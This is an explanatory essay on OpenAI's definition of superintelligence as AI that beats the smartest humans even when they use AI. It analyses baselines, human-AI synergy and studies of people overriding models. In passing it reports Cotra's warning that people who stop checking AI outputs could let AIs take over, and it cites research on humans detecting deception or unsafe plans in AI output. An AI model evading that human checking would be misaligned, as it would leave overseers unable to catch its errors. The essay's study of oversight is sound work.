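# Superintelligence that outperforms humans assisted by AI: what the claim means and how to test it

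## What does it mean to outperform people who have AI?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that surpasses humans at intellectual work in general. Writers have disagreed for decades about which people it must surpass and by how much. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" gave an unusual answer, defining superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" (quoted in Cyber Daily, *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI*, 2026).

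Grammatically, "they" could refer to the humans or the AI systems. OpenAI almost certainly means the humans, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, had proposed nearly the same bar four months earlier in wording that could only mean the humans. The AI under test therefore has to outperform a very able person who is using an AI system.

The paper is about economic policy. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would pay returns to every citizen, higher taxes on capital gains at the top, trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, audits for the most powerful models, and plans for containing dangerous systems that are already loose. OpenAI gave the approach of superintelligence as the reason for all these proposals. As evidence that the transition had begun, it said that leading systems had progressed from tasks that take a person minutes to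 tasks that take hours. It expected them to handle projects that take several months if progress continued.

Altman explained the timing at an OpenAI forum on the day of publication (transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay*, 2026). He said that extremely capable models were close and that political systems decide better when they have had time to argue first. He added that the company might be wrong and might "hit some wall". In The Decoder's account of the proposals, the definition gives a sense of scale, but none of them depends on proof that a system has met it. Extra support for displaced workers, for instance, would start when warning indicators for the labour market pass set thresholds.

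### How OpenAI arrived at this bar

OpenAI has changed the human side of the comparison several times. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older and looser term for AI that can do most of what people can do. The company thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and carry out "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". This prediction has two baselines, or levels of performance to compare a system against. Individual experts are the baseline for skill, and a whole organisation is the baseline for output. OpenAI did not specify whether the experts have AI tools.

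In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that in another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). This version compares AI with unaided people, while the April 2026 wording compares it with people who use AI, which is a harder standard to meet. Suppose a chemist uses an AI system to find a new catalyst that she could never have found without it. Her discovery comes close to being evidence for superintelligence on the September wording, but on the April wording the AI has to do better than she did with its help.

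By December 2025, Sam Altman was defining superintelligence by comparison with people who have AI. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, he conceded that nobody had ever defined AGI, suggested agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by", and offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence as the next step. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent when it can do a better job as President of the United States, as chief executive of a major company or as the scientist in charge of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* includes the passage.

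Presidents and chief executives work through thousands of other people, so comparing the system with one of them in practice includes their organisation, even though the stated comparison is with an individual. The April paper dropped the references to these offices and kept "the smartest humans", which makes the standard broader and harder to picture.

Altman sometimes omits the clause about assistance. Angelo (2026) reported that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point be able to do a better job as head of a major company "than any executive, certainly me", without mentioning what AI the executive might have. Journalists omit the clause too. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), published the same day as the April paper, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans, without adding that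 those humans might have AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described it as software that can outperform humans "at all kinds of tasks". Both articles describe an easier bar than outperforming humans who have AI.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits could rise as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". OpenAI did not say whether those capabilities include a person's AI tools. If they do, every better AI assistant would raise the limit on superintelligence.

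OpenAI favours perplexity as the yardstick for such limits, alongside other evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains perplexity as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It can rank models, but no human takes part in the measurement, so someone would still have to work out what a given value means for a contest with people, with or without AI.

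### The older definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition of superintelligence in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. His baseline is a single person, the cleverest available, working without tools. Good had little reason to consider people assisted by AI, since AI assistants did not exist yet.

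Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, wrote of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. He meant humans in general, rather than one genius or an institution, and his definition, too, doesn't specify what tools they have. Bostrom required a wide margin, whereas OpenAI's wording omits "greatly", so a narrow win would be enough, though against a stronger opponent. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. It could greatly outperform unaided people in virtually all fields and still lose to some of them once they have AI, or it could narrowly outperform the assisted experts of its day without the vast superiority that Bostrom had in mind.

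The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google have tried to quantify the idea. Their scheme, as described in The Conversation's *What is AI superintelligence?*, has six levels of performance, from "no AI" to "superhuman", and rates narrow systems separately from general ones. A "competent" system is as good as half of skilled adults. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, counts as a narrow "virtuoso" system, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, counts as a narrow "superhuman" one.

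The ranking compares AI with individual people working without their tools, which causes a problem in one of the article's own examples. An image generator might rate as a virtuoso because 99% of people could not draw or paint the pictures it produces, even though almost anyone could produce them by using the generator.

### Four performances, and two kinds of gain

To say who outperformed whom, we need to distinguish four performers. The *system alone* is the AI under test, working without human input after someone sets the task. The *unassisted human* does the task without AI tools. The *assisted human* does it with an AI assistant and decides what to submit. The *assistant alone* is that same assistant working without the human. It may be the system under test, an older model or another product; which one is unclear from OpenAI's sentence.

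As an example with invented numbers, suppose a long document contains 100 errors and we score each proofreader, human or AI, only by how many they catch.

| Who reads the document | Errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unassisted human: an editor with a pencil | 70 |
| Assistant alone: the checker in her word processor | 85 |
| Assisted human: the editor using the checker | 93 |
| System alone: a new AI proofreader | 90 |

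The editor catches 93 errors with the checker and 70 without it. This is *augmentation*, which means that the assisted human does better than the same person unassisted. The checker catches 85 by itself, so there is also *synergy*, which means that the assisted human does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If H is the unassisted human's score, A is the assistant's and HA is the assisted human's, then augmentation is HA > H and synergy is HA > max(H, A).

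Synergy is harder to achieve than augmentation when the assistant is the stronger party, as it is here. The editor has to catch errors that the checker misses and leave its correct flags alone. If she distrusted the checker and dismissed enough correct flags, the two might catch 80 errors together. That would still be augmentation, because she would catch fewer on her own, but it wouldn't be synergy, because the checker alone would catch 85.

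Let S be the score of the system alone. People usually call a result superhuman when S > H, and the new proofreader meets that standard, 90 to 70. OpenAI's standard is S > HA, which the proofreader misses on the figures in the table, 90 to 93. If the distrustful editor took this editor's place, the proofreader would easily meet OpenAI's standard with the same score of 90, because the distrustful editor makes worse use of the checker. A system can also meet the standard when there is synergy between the human and the AI. A program that caught 96 errors would beat the editor and her checker at their best.

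One objection to the assisted baseline, raised in Assodigitale's *OpenAI*, an Italian commentary on Altman's December proposal, is that help from AI makes it harder to separate the human's contribution from what the machine can do alone. This is true of the assisted score by itself, which is why the assistant is also measured alone. The editor adds 8 points to the checker's score, raising it from 85 to 93. Where the person adds nothing or lowers the score, the comparison is effectively with an AI.

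### Why a superhuman score does not answer the question

An ordinary superhuman score compares a system with people who lack the tools they would really use. In 2026 Clifford Sosin, quoted by Noahpinion, declared that superintelligence had already arrived and proposed a test for doubters. They would talk to Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, and then to "your ten smartest friends", for an hour each, and judge which is smarter. This is an informal but reasonable way to compare the model (S) with unassisted people (H). But the friends can use Fable 5 too, and presumably would if something important depended on the answer. The test doesn't measure whether the model would still outperform them when they do.

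Even a careful comparison of AI with human experts may not show whether AI outperforms experts who use it. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI with human experts on business tasks. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a newsletter summary of the December 2025 interview and not a strong source, GPT-5.2 Pro beat or tied the experts 74% of the time. If accurate, that figure helps a manager compare the model's work with an expert's. To find out whether the expert still adds anything, the manager would need a separate score for experts who could use GPT-5.2 Pro and correct its work. Those experts might have beaten the model on many of the tasks it won, or they might have copied its answers unchanged.

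A system usually looks better when compared with unassisted people than with assisted ones, because most people do better with help. But a misleading assistant can make its user perform worse than they would alone, and then the unassisted human is harder to beat. Taken literally, OpenAI's "even when" covers this case, because it requires the system to outperform the smartest humans both with AI and without it.

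### Whose interests the definition serves

The company that wrote this definition sells AI systems, and critics of the April paper emphasized this. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", though she thought the paper deserved serious attention. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thinks that the proposals are politically difficult and will not happen on their own, and that OpenAI would do better to spend its lobbying money supporting them.

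Both were talking about the paper as a whole. An older complaint is about the word "superintelligence" itself. After Altman spoke at the DealBook Summit in December 2024, The Verge Today published the observation that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. This was convenient, because moving the more ambitious meaning to a new term makes AGI easier to declare, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an exit clause that would apply once OpenAI declared it. The Washington Times (2025) relayed a report that the two companies had privately defined AGI as $100 billion in profit.

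The clause about assistance also suits a sales message, since it assumes that the smartest people will be using AI. And it gives OpenAI a goal that moves further away as AI improves, because better assistants also improve the people using them. A company can say it is approaching such a goal for a long time. Being able to say this has become more useful since the autumn of 2026, when the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A firm that wanted to stay outside such rules would like a definition that is hard to meet.

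OpenAI made superintelligence harder to announce by choosing people assisted by AI as its baseline, which a firm that wanted credit for reaching superintelligence would not do. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the company was already saying that some systems outperform the smartest humans at some of the most challenging intellectual tasks. With unaided people as the baseline, OpenAI could have argued that only breadth was missing. Commercial motives could therefore favor either a higher or a lower bar, so they are a poor guide to whether this bar is a good one.

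The better argument for the bar is practical. A hospital considering letting an AI system read scans by itself probably has radiologists who use AI, or could soon. It needs to know whether the readings get better or worse without the radiologist, and showing that the system beats unaided radiologists doesn't answer that. The comparison with AI-assisted people also matters to anyone who hopes that people will be able to check what a very capable system does, since those people will have AI too.

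## Which people, with which AI, and what counts as losing?

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks from one profession, a new AI system working alone solves 80 and an older model solves 60. A specialist solves 40 without AI and 72 with the older model. With the new system, she could plausibly solve slightly fewer tasks than it solves alone, say 78, or slightly more, say 83.

The system beats the unassisted specialist by 40 tasks and the specialist with the older model by 8. Against the specialist who has the new system, it wins by 2 tasks if she solves 78 and loses by 3 if she solves 83. Someone who says that the system "outperforms people assisted by AI" could therefore mean people with the older model, whom it beats, or people with the new system, whom it may not beat. OpenAI's definition does not specify which AI assists the people, which people count, which tasks they do, how much time and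 money each side may spend, or how large the win has to be.

### The assistant and the people

AI companies have their newest models before their customers do. Until the new system goes on sale, the specialist has to use the older model. If she scores 72 with it and the new system scores 80 on its own, the company can truthfully say that its system outperforms her with the best AI she can buy. Once she can buy the new system, that statement becomes false if she scores 83 with it, even though the system hasn't changed.

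A stricter rule would let her use anything on the market, including a rival company's model or several models that check one another's work. Professionals would work this way if the job mattered. But the result would be hard to reproduce, because the products on sale change from month to month.

The scores of 78 and 83 could also come from within one profession. Suppose twenty specialists take the test with the new system, and they average 78 while the best of them solves 83. The system then outperforms the typical specialist with AI but loses to the best one. OpenAI's phrase "the smartest humans" suggests comparing the system with the best one, as does Altman's earlier wording, "than any person can", which a single counterexample would refute. The top score among twenty people is partly luck, though, so a careful comparison would give the winner 100 new tasks before counting her as better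 than the system. She may also not be the smartest of the twenty. Knowing where the system goes wrong helps a lot, and a less brilliant colleague who has used it every day for a year might know that better.

Teams should be harder to beat than individuals. Five specialists who share the system can divide the checking so that each handles the part they know best. A system could outperform every individual assisted by AI and still lose to a hospital department or law firm assisted by AI, which is often what a client would hire instead.

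### The tasks

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence quotes this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The definition specifies the tasks but not the tools people have, the reverse of the superintelligence definition. Even "most economically valuable work" is vague enough to argue about. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra was among those who disagreed.

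If the claim covers nearly all intellectual work, whether it is true depends on the system's weakest field. A participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of AI forecasts, applied Amdahl's law to a similar problem in AI research. The law, which comes from computing, states that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If AI gives no help with 1% of the workload, research can go at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 99%. The participant conceded that this is oversimplified, since a system that chooses excellent experiments can partly make up for slowness in running them. But as long as people are better at the remaining 1%, a person with AI can still contribute to the whole job.

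Measured ability depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that this horizon was about 20 times longer on some software engineering (SWE) tasks than on METR's own set. These tasks needed few new ideas, and the AI could check its work easily by writing tests and revising its code until it passed. The post put the horizon on them at between a month and several years, though much shorter if the model had to succeed 90% of the time. It also described AI's taste and judgment as quite bad in many domains. A test would therefore favour the AI if it used checkable programming tasks and the person if it used judgment calls.

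Dull tasks matter too, because a system could outperform the smartest humans at physics and strategy and still need human help with routine work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tried AI on tasks from the writer's own job and counted a task as complete only if the writer would want to use the result. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack and to Epoch's website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI-equipped browser, moved some of the article but had serious trouble with the footnotes. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026, and then only very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

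### Time, money and margin

Suppose the new system costs $2 a task working alone, and the specialist and the system together cost $20. Over 100 tasks, the pair solves 83 for $2,000, and the system alone solves 80 for $200. The pair's three extra solutions therefore cost $600 each. That would be worth paying to a hospital that needs a correct diagnosis, but not to a shop that wants a better product description.

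The system could instead spend the whole $2,000 trying each task ten times. That might take it past 83, but it might not help if the system can't tell which of its ten answers is right.

Forecasters have had to specify limits on the AI's time or cost. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses METR's time horizon and adds the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as humans. Redwood Research assumed that the AI could spend roughly what a human would cost for the same work. Both rules become stricter once the humans have AI. If a programmer with an assistant needs one day instead of five, her labour costs a fifth as much, and the system competing with her has a much smaller budget.

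The system's lead of 80 to 78 is too small to mean much on 100 tasks. If the system and the specialist got different results on ten of them, the system would have been right on six and the specialist on four. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about three times in four. If the system kept its two-point lead over many thousands of tasks, it would satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Bostrom's.

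### Why a person with the same system need never lose

The specialist who scored 78 could have scored 80 by submitting the assistant's answer unchanged on every task, which is called *deference*. Instead, she replaced some of the assistant's answers with her own, and these *overrides* lowered her score by two tasks overall.

A person assisted by the same system can always defer to it and get exactly its score. So if deferring takes no extra time or money, she never has to do worse than the system. She can lose only by overriding correct answers more often than she corrects wrong ones, or by using time and money that the system alone would not need.

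With the older model, "always defer" guarantees her only 60. She scored 72 and still lost to the new system by 8. She may have used her assistant perfectly and lost only because the older model was too weak. That would be a different finding from people making a good system worse.

If the smartest humans have the same system, use it as well as anyone could, and aren't penalized for the time they take, the system can at best tie with them, however capable it becomes. OpenAI's definition can therefore be met only if it assumes that the humans have a weaker assistant, make mistakes in using it, or are penalized for the time they take.

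The argument assumes that the person can get the same answers as the system. She needs the same computing budget, tools and permissions. Many models give different answers when they run twice, so she may also need the output of the same run. She must also pass the answers on in time. She can do this easily with a written report, but she cannot do it for a system that makes hundreds of decisions a second. On a project that lasts a year, deferring to the system means approving thousands of steps, and each takes a moment to read.

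The specialist can match the system by always deferring to it, and to do that she only needs to know that it solves 80 of the 100 tasks and she solves 40. To beat it, she has to find and correct some of its 20 failures without spoiling as many of its 80 successes. This is difficult because the system is twice as successful as she is, and its wrong answers may look right to her. She may also have reasons not to defer even when deferring would raise her score. For example, the system's record might come from easier tasks than the one in front of her, or she might be the one sued if the answer is wrong.

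On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described the wider problem of when to rely on what AI systems produce. Checking everything slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they "hand the AIs the power to take over". Deferring to an AI may be a bad policy even if it doesn't lower test scores, because the scores leave out what happens if the system turns out to be untrustworthy.

Some informal evidence suggests that a little human attention still helped in early 2026. A researcher at Redwood Research ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on software projects that would take people years and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The AIs often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who barely knew the project. The researcher expected that 15 minutes of tips every day or so would help a lot, but also found the AIs poor at taking advice. This was one person's judgment, nobody measured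 the gain, and newer models have since come out. The AIs were also not working entirely alone, because the researcher had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to keep going.

Someone who always defers to an AI adds nothing to the score. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that computers alone would crush teams of humans and computers at chess if the goal were to win as many games as possible per dollar. A team could still draw against a computer if the human deferred to their AI teammate on every move, but the human would be "pure deadweight".

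The specialist who defers to the AI may be useful in other ways. She can choose which tasks to take on, sign the result and answer for it in court, and some clients will pay for that. A specialist who reads all 100 answers closely and agrees with every one is a harder case. If 20 of the answers are wrong, her checking has added nothing on these tasks, though it might catch a cruder failure on others.

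### Cotra's three thresholds

Cotra makes such claims precise by asking what would happen to a whole sector if one side disappeared. She argues that the choice of definition matters more as the milestone gets closer, and that changing it can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

Cotra's lowest threshold is *adequacy*, which a sector reaches when machines could produce some output, however little, with no humans. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters need people to run them, so yields would fall by 100% without people. Cotra guesses that they would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

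A sector reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing all the people would. People may still be better at many important subtasks at that point. The sector reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra describes this as the point where humans are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of feeding them.

These thresholds match comparisons in the invented example. Let H again be the score of the unassisted human, S the score of the system alone and HA the score of the human using that system. Removing the humans changes the score from HA to S, and removing the AI changes it from HA to H. Adequacy therefore means S > 0, parity means S > H, and supremacy means S > HA. The new system has passed adequacy and parity, since it solves 80 tasks and the specialist alone solves 40. It has reached supremacy only if she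 solves 78 with it, because that is fewer than the 80 it solves alone.

If she solves 83, her departure reduces output by less than 4%. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as a slowdown of less than 25% after the leading company fires all its technical staff, and Redwood Research uses a threshold of about 5%. The system would pass both tests and still lose to the specialist who uses it, so "fully automated" is a weaker claim than OpenAI's.

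OpenAI's wording corresponds to supremacy on Cotra's scale if the assistant is the same system. If the assistant is an older model, it falls between parity and supremacy, as long as the older model helps its user, but less than the new one would. The match is approximate, because Cotra counts costs and OpenAI does not mention them. Cotra's test also removes everyone in the sector, including people who get in the way, so output might rise even if a few of the best people were still contributing. OpenAI's wording requires the system to outperform those few as well.

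Cotra applies the three thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI needs to run. Early in 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, although she "wouldn't be totally shocked" if it had. She expected that if AI agents had to carry on without people, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. She thought supremacy would follow within another year, because parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands.

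Redwood Research gives her median date for parity in AI research as early 2030, and for parity in AI production as mid-2032. Its own medians for similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034, though its production milestone also requires AI to be able to win wars. The gap between two such medians is longer than the wait the forecaster expects, because each forecast includes a small chance of a very long delay. For example, Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts across research fields are about 3.5 years apart, but it expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

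These dates are mostly for parity, so they aren't estimates of when AI will outperform people who have AI. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts by the early 2030s at any task they can do remotely from a computer. That isn't such an estimate either, because the description doesn't mention the experts having AI tools of their own.

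The production dates are much more controversial. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. This is close to adequacy in AI production. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He points to delivery robots that worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere, the difficulty of building durable hands, and knowledge that chip workers have never written down. Cotra replies that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and that companies will profit from training AI on what those workers know.

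Lee accepts that an AI might be able to run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people. Humans would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Everything would stop without them, so AI production would not even count as adequate. Yet the system might already make every decision better than the smartest humans assisted by AI. OpenAI's bar concerns intellectual performance, so a system could meet it while still depending on people for physical work.

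### Four versions of the claim

In every version below, both sides do the same tasks, the system may spend no more than the assisted people and their assistant spend together, and its lead must be too large to be explained by chance. The system can spend the equivalent of the people's pay on extra computing, so it has a chance of beating even people who always defer to their assistant.

If the twenty specialists still averaged 78 over many more tasks, with a best score of 83, the new system would meet the same-system version but not the best-human version. OpenAI's wording is closest to the best-human version if it refers to one field, and to the general version if "superintelligence" has its usual broad meaning.

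| Version | Whom the system alone must outperform | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older-assistant | Typical professionals using an older or weaker model | One named field |
| Same-system | Typical professionals using the system itself | One named field |
| Best-human | The best individuals and teams, using any AI, including the system itself | One named field |
| General | The best individuals and teams, using any AI, including the system itself | Nearly all intellectual work |

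## When can a person still improve on a stronger system?

A person who can use the stronger system can match it by deferring to it. To do better, she must sometimes be right when it is wrong, and she must be able to tell those cases from the ones where she is wrong. Telling them apart is usually the harder part, and it gets harder as the system improves.

Suppose that a reviewer at an insurance company and an AI system both judge whether claims are fraudulent. The system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%. Their errors are independent, which means that she is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when the system is wrong about it. Out of 1,000 claims, we would expect this:

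| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer wrong | 180 | 20 |

The reviewer and the system disagree on 260 claims. Because the question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right about each claim. The reviewer is right on 80 and the system on 180. If she overrode the system on all 260, she would gain 80 correct answers, lose 180 and end up with her own score of 80%.

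### How selective she has to be

Let m be the system's accuracy and h the reviewer's. She is right and the system wrong on a share h(1−m) of all claims, and the reverse happens on a share m(1−h). Let g be the fraction of the first group that she overrides, and b the fraction of the second group. With her overrides, the accuracy is

m + g·h(1−m) − b·m(1−h).

This is higher than m only if g·h(1−m) is greater than b·m(1−h), or

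g/b > m(1−h) / ((1−m)h).

For m = 0.90 and h = 0.80, the right-hand side is 0.18/0.08, or 2.25. So to improve on the system, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override it when they disagree and it is wrong as when they disagree and it is right. If she overrides it in half of the 80 disagreements where she is right, she gains 40 correct answers, so she must override it in fewer than 40 of the 180 where she is wrong.

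Suppose a new version of the system is right 99% of the time. The factor rises to 24.75. In 1,000 claims, the system now makes only 10 errors, and she gets 8 of those claims right. But she still makes 200 errors of her own, and the system is right on 198 of those. If she correctly overrides the system on half of the 8, she improves on its accuracy only if she wrongly overrides it on at most 3 of the 198. The better system leaves her fewer errors to correct, but she makes as many of her own as before. When the two disagree, she is now right 4% of the time, down from 31% with the old system.

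The factor also equals the system's odds of being right divided by hers. The new system's odds are 99 to 1 and hers are 4 to 1, so the factor is 24.75. If she became 95% accurate, her odds would be 19 to 1 and the factor would fall to about 5.

She can still improve on a system that is more accurate than she is on average, as long as she knows where she is better. Suppose that half of the claims are about cars and half about medical bills, and that she is 95% accurate on cars and 65% on medical bills. The system is 90% accurate on both. If she decides the car claims and leaves the rest to the system, they get 92.5% right together. The 99% system is more accurate than she is on both kinds of claim, so dividing the work this way would make the results worse.

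### When they make the same mistakes

If someone could always pick the right answer whenever the reviewer or the system had it, they would get only 20 claims wrong, the ones that both got wrong. The maximum accuracy for the reviewer and the 90% system together is therefore 98%, assuming their errors are independent. If she is wrong about every claim that the system gets wrong, the maximum is 90%, and even perfect judgment about when to override the system would not improve on its accuracy.

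People and an AI can share some mistakes but not others. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, with tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan in an AI's output. Committees of three unassisted people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on almost 22%. Shared mistakes therefore removed a good part of the room for improvement, but always choosing the correct answer when either had it would still have scored 78%.

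The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. For the insurance example, the share of claims that both get wrong is

(1−h)(1−m) + ρ√(h(1−h)m(1−m)),

where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.41, the reviewer and the 90% system are both wrong on about 69 claims instead of 20. She can correct at most 31 of the system's errors, the ceiling falls from 98% to 93%, and the break-even factor rises from 2.25 to more than 4.

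Errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so people's judgments added more new information than a second model's. This comparison matters because a company could easily run several models instead of paying a reviewer.

People had less room to improve on the model in an earlier test by an overlapping team. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people, who scored 49.9%, with GPT-5-mini, which scored 68.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Given the 19-point gap, the model must have been right and the people wrong on about 28%. To break even, people would therefore have had to be about three times as likely to override the model when only they were right as when only the model was right. The participants were members of the public, and specialists would probably have done better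 on the graduate-level science questions.

In both projects, finding the useful human answers was the bigger problem. The researchers tried to do this with automatic rules that chose the human or the AI answer according to how confident each was. The best rule that Xu and colleagues found scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that their study was far too small to distinguish from chance. On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations and let each use whichever rule did best on the test itself. On average, the configurations still scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

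Giving people help from the AI didn't solve this. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose on the items it got right. These comparisons between conditions aren't clean estimates of cause and effect, but they point to a problem with the insurance example, which assumes that the reviewer makes up her own mind. If she sees the system's answer first, her errors may become more like its errors.

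### What theory can guarantee

A person and an AI could each give an honest probability, and a fixed rule could combine the two into a yes-or-no answer. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The proof assumes that each party's probabilities are calibrated, so that events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The result leaves room for an arrangement in which one party steps in only to correct "obvious" errors by the other.

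Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to calculate how correlated the members' errors can be before teaming up stops helping. In their model, the human and the AI each receive a noisy signal about a yes-or-no question. The signal comes from one bell curve if the correct answer is yes and from another if it is no, and each member's confidence depends on where their signal falls. The further apart the curves are, the more a member's confidence reveals about whether their answer is right. A rule then combines the two answers and confidence scores, for example by following whichever member is more confident after weighting for reliability.

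They derive a threshold for the correlation. Some rule of this kind beats both parties if the correlation is below the threshold, but none does if it is at or above it. They argue that when errors overlap heavily, most of the remaining disagreements are cases where both signals were weak, so both parties are close to guessing and their confidence can't show who is right.

The idea of a threshold is more convincing than the formula for calculating it. The formula is exact only for two equally accurate parties who do barely better than chance, in which case the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. The paper's plain-English explanation applies this to parties with 80% accuracy, then says that near-perfect parties need a correlation near zero. This is inconsistent, because a threshold equal to accuracy would rise towards 1 as the parties improved. For the insurance reviewer and the 90% system,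 the formula gives a threshold of 3.1, which is meaningless because correlations cannot exceed 1. A footnote includes the caveat that the threshold for accurate or unequal parties also depends on how informative their confidence is.

The tests used image recognition. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, on pictures from 16 categories, predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.94. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 points on average, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. These results support the general pattern but don't cover conversations in which the parties work out a new answer together. The paper also acknowledges that severely overconfident language models violate its assumptions about confidence.

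The main result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) covers yes-or-no decisions in which a person answers, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. It doesn't require independent errors or any theory of confidence. Suppose the AI is more accurate and the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. Then the final decisions are more accurate than either party's answers if and only if the person's good overrides of the AI outnumber the bad ones. With independent errors, this becomes the break-even rule for the insurance reviewer. When the person is more accurate, switching to the AI's answer has to fix more errors than it introduces.

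They applied this to seven sets of medical data. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts. "Reached" is how many times as likely clinicians were to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, and "needed" is the ratio above which they would do better than the AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Needed | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
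| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.72 | 2.74 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.94 | 4.70 |

None of the four studies where the AI was clearly more accurate showed synergy. The radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and finished 3 points below it. In all three cases of synergy, the clinicians on their own were at least as accurate as the AI.

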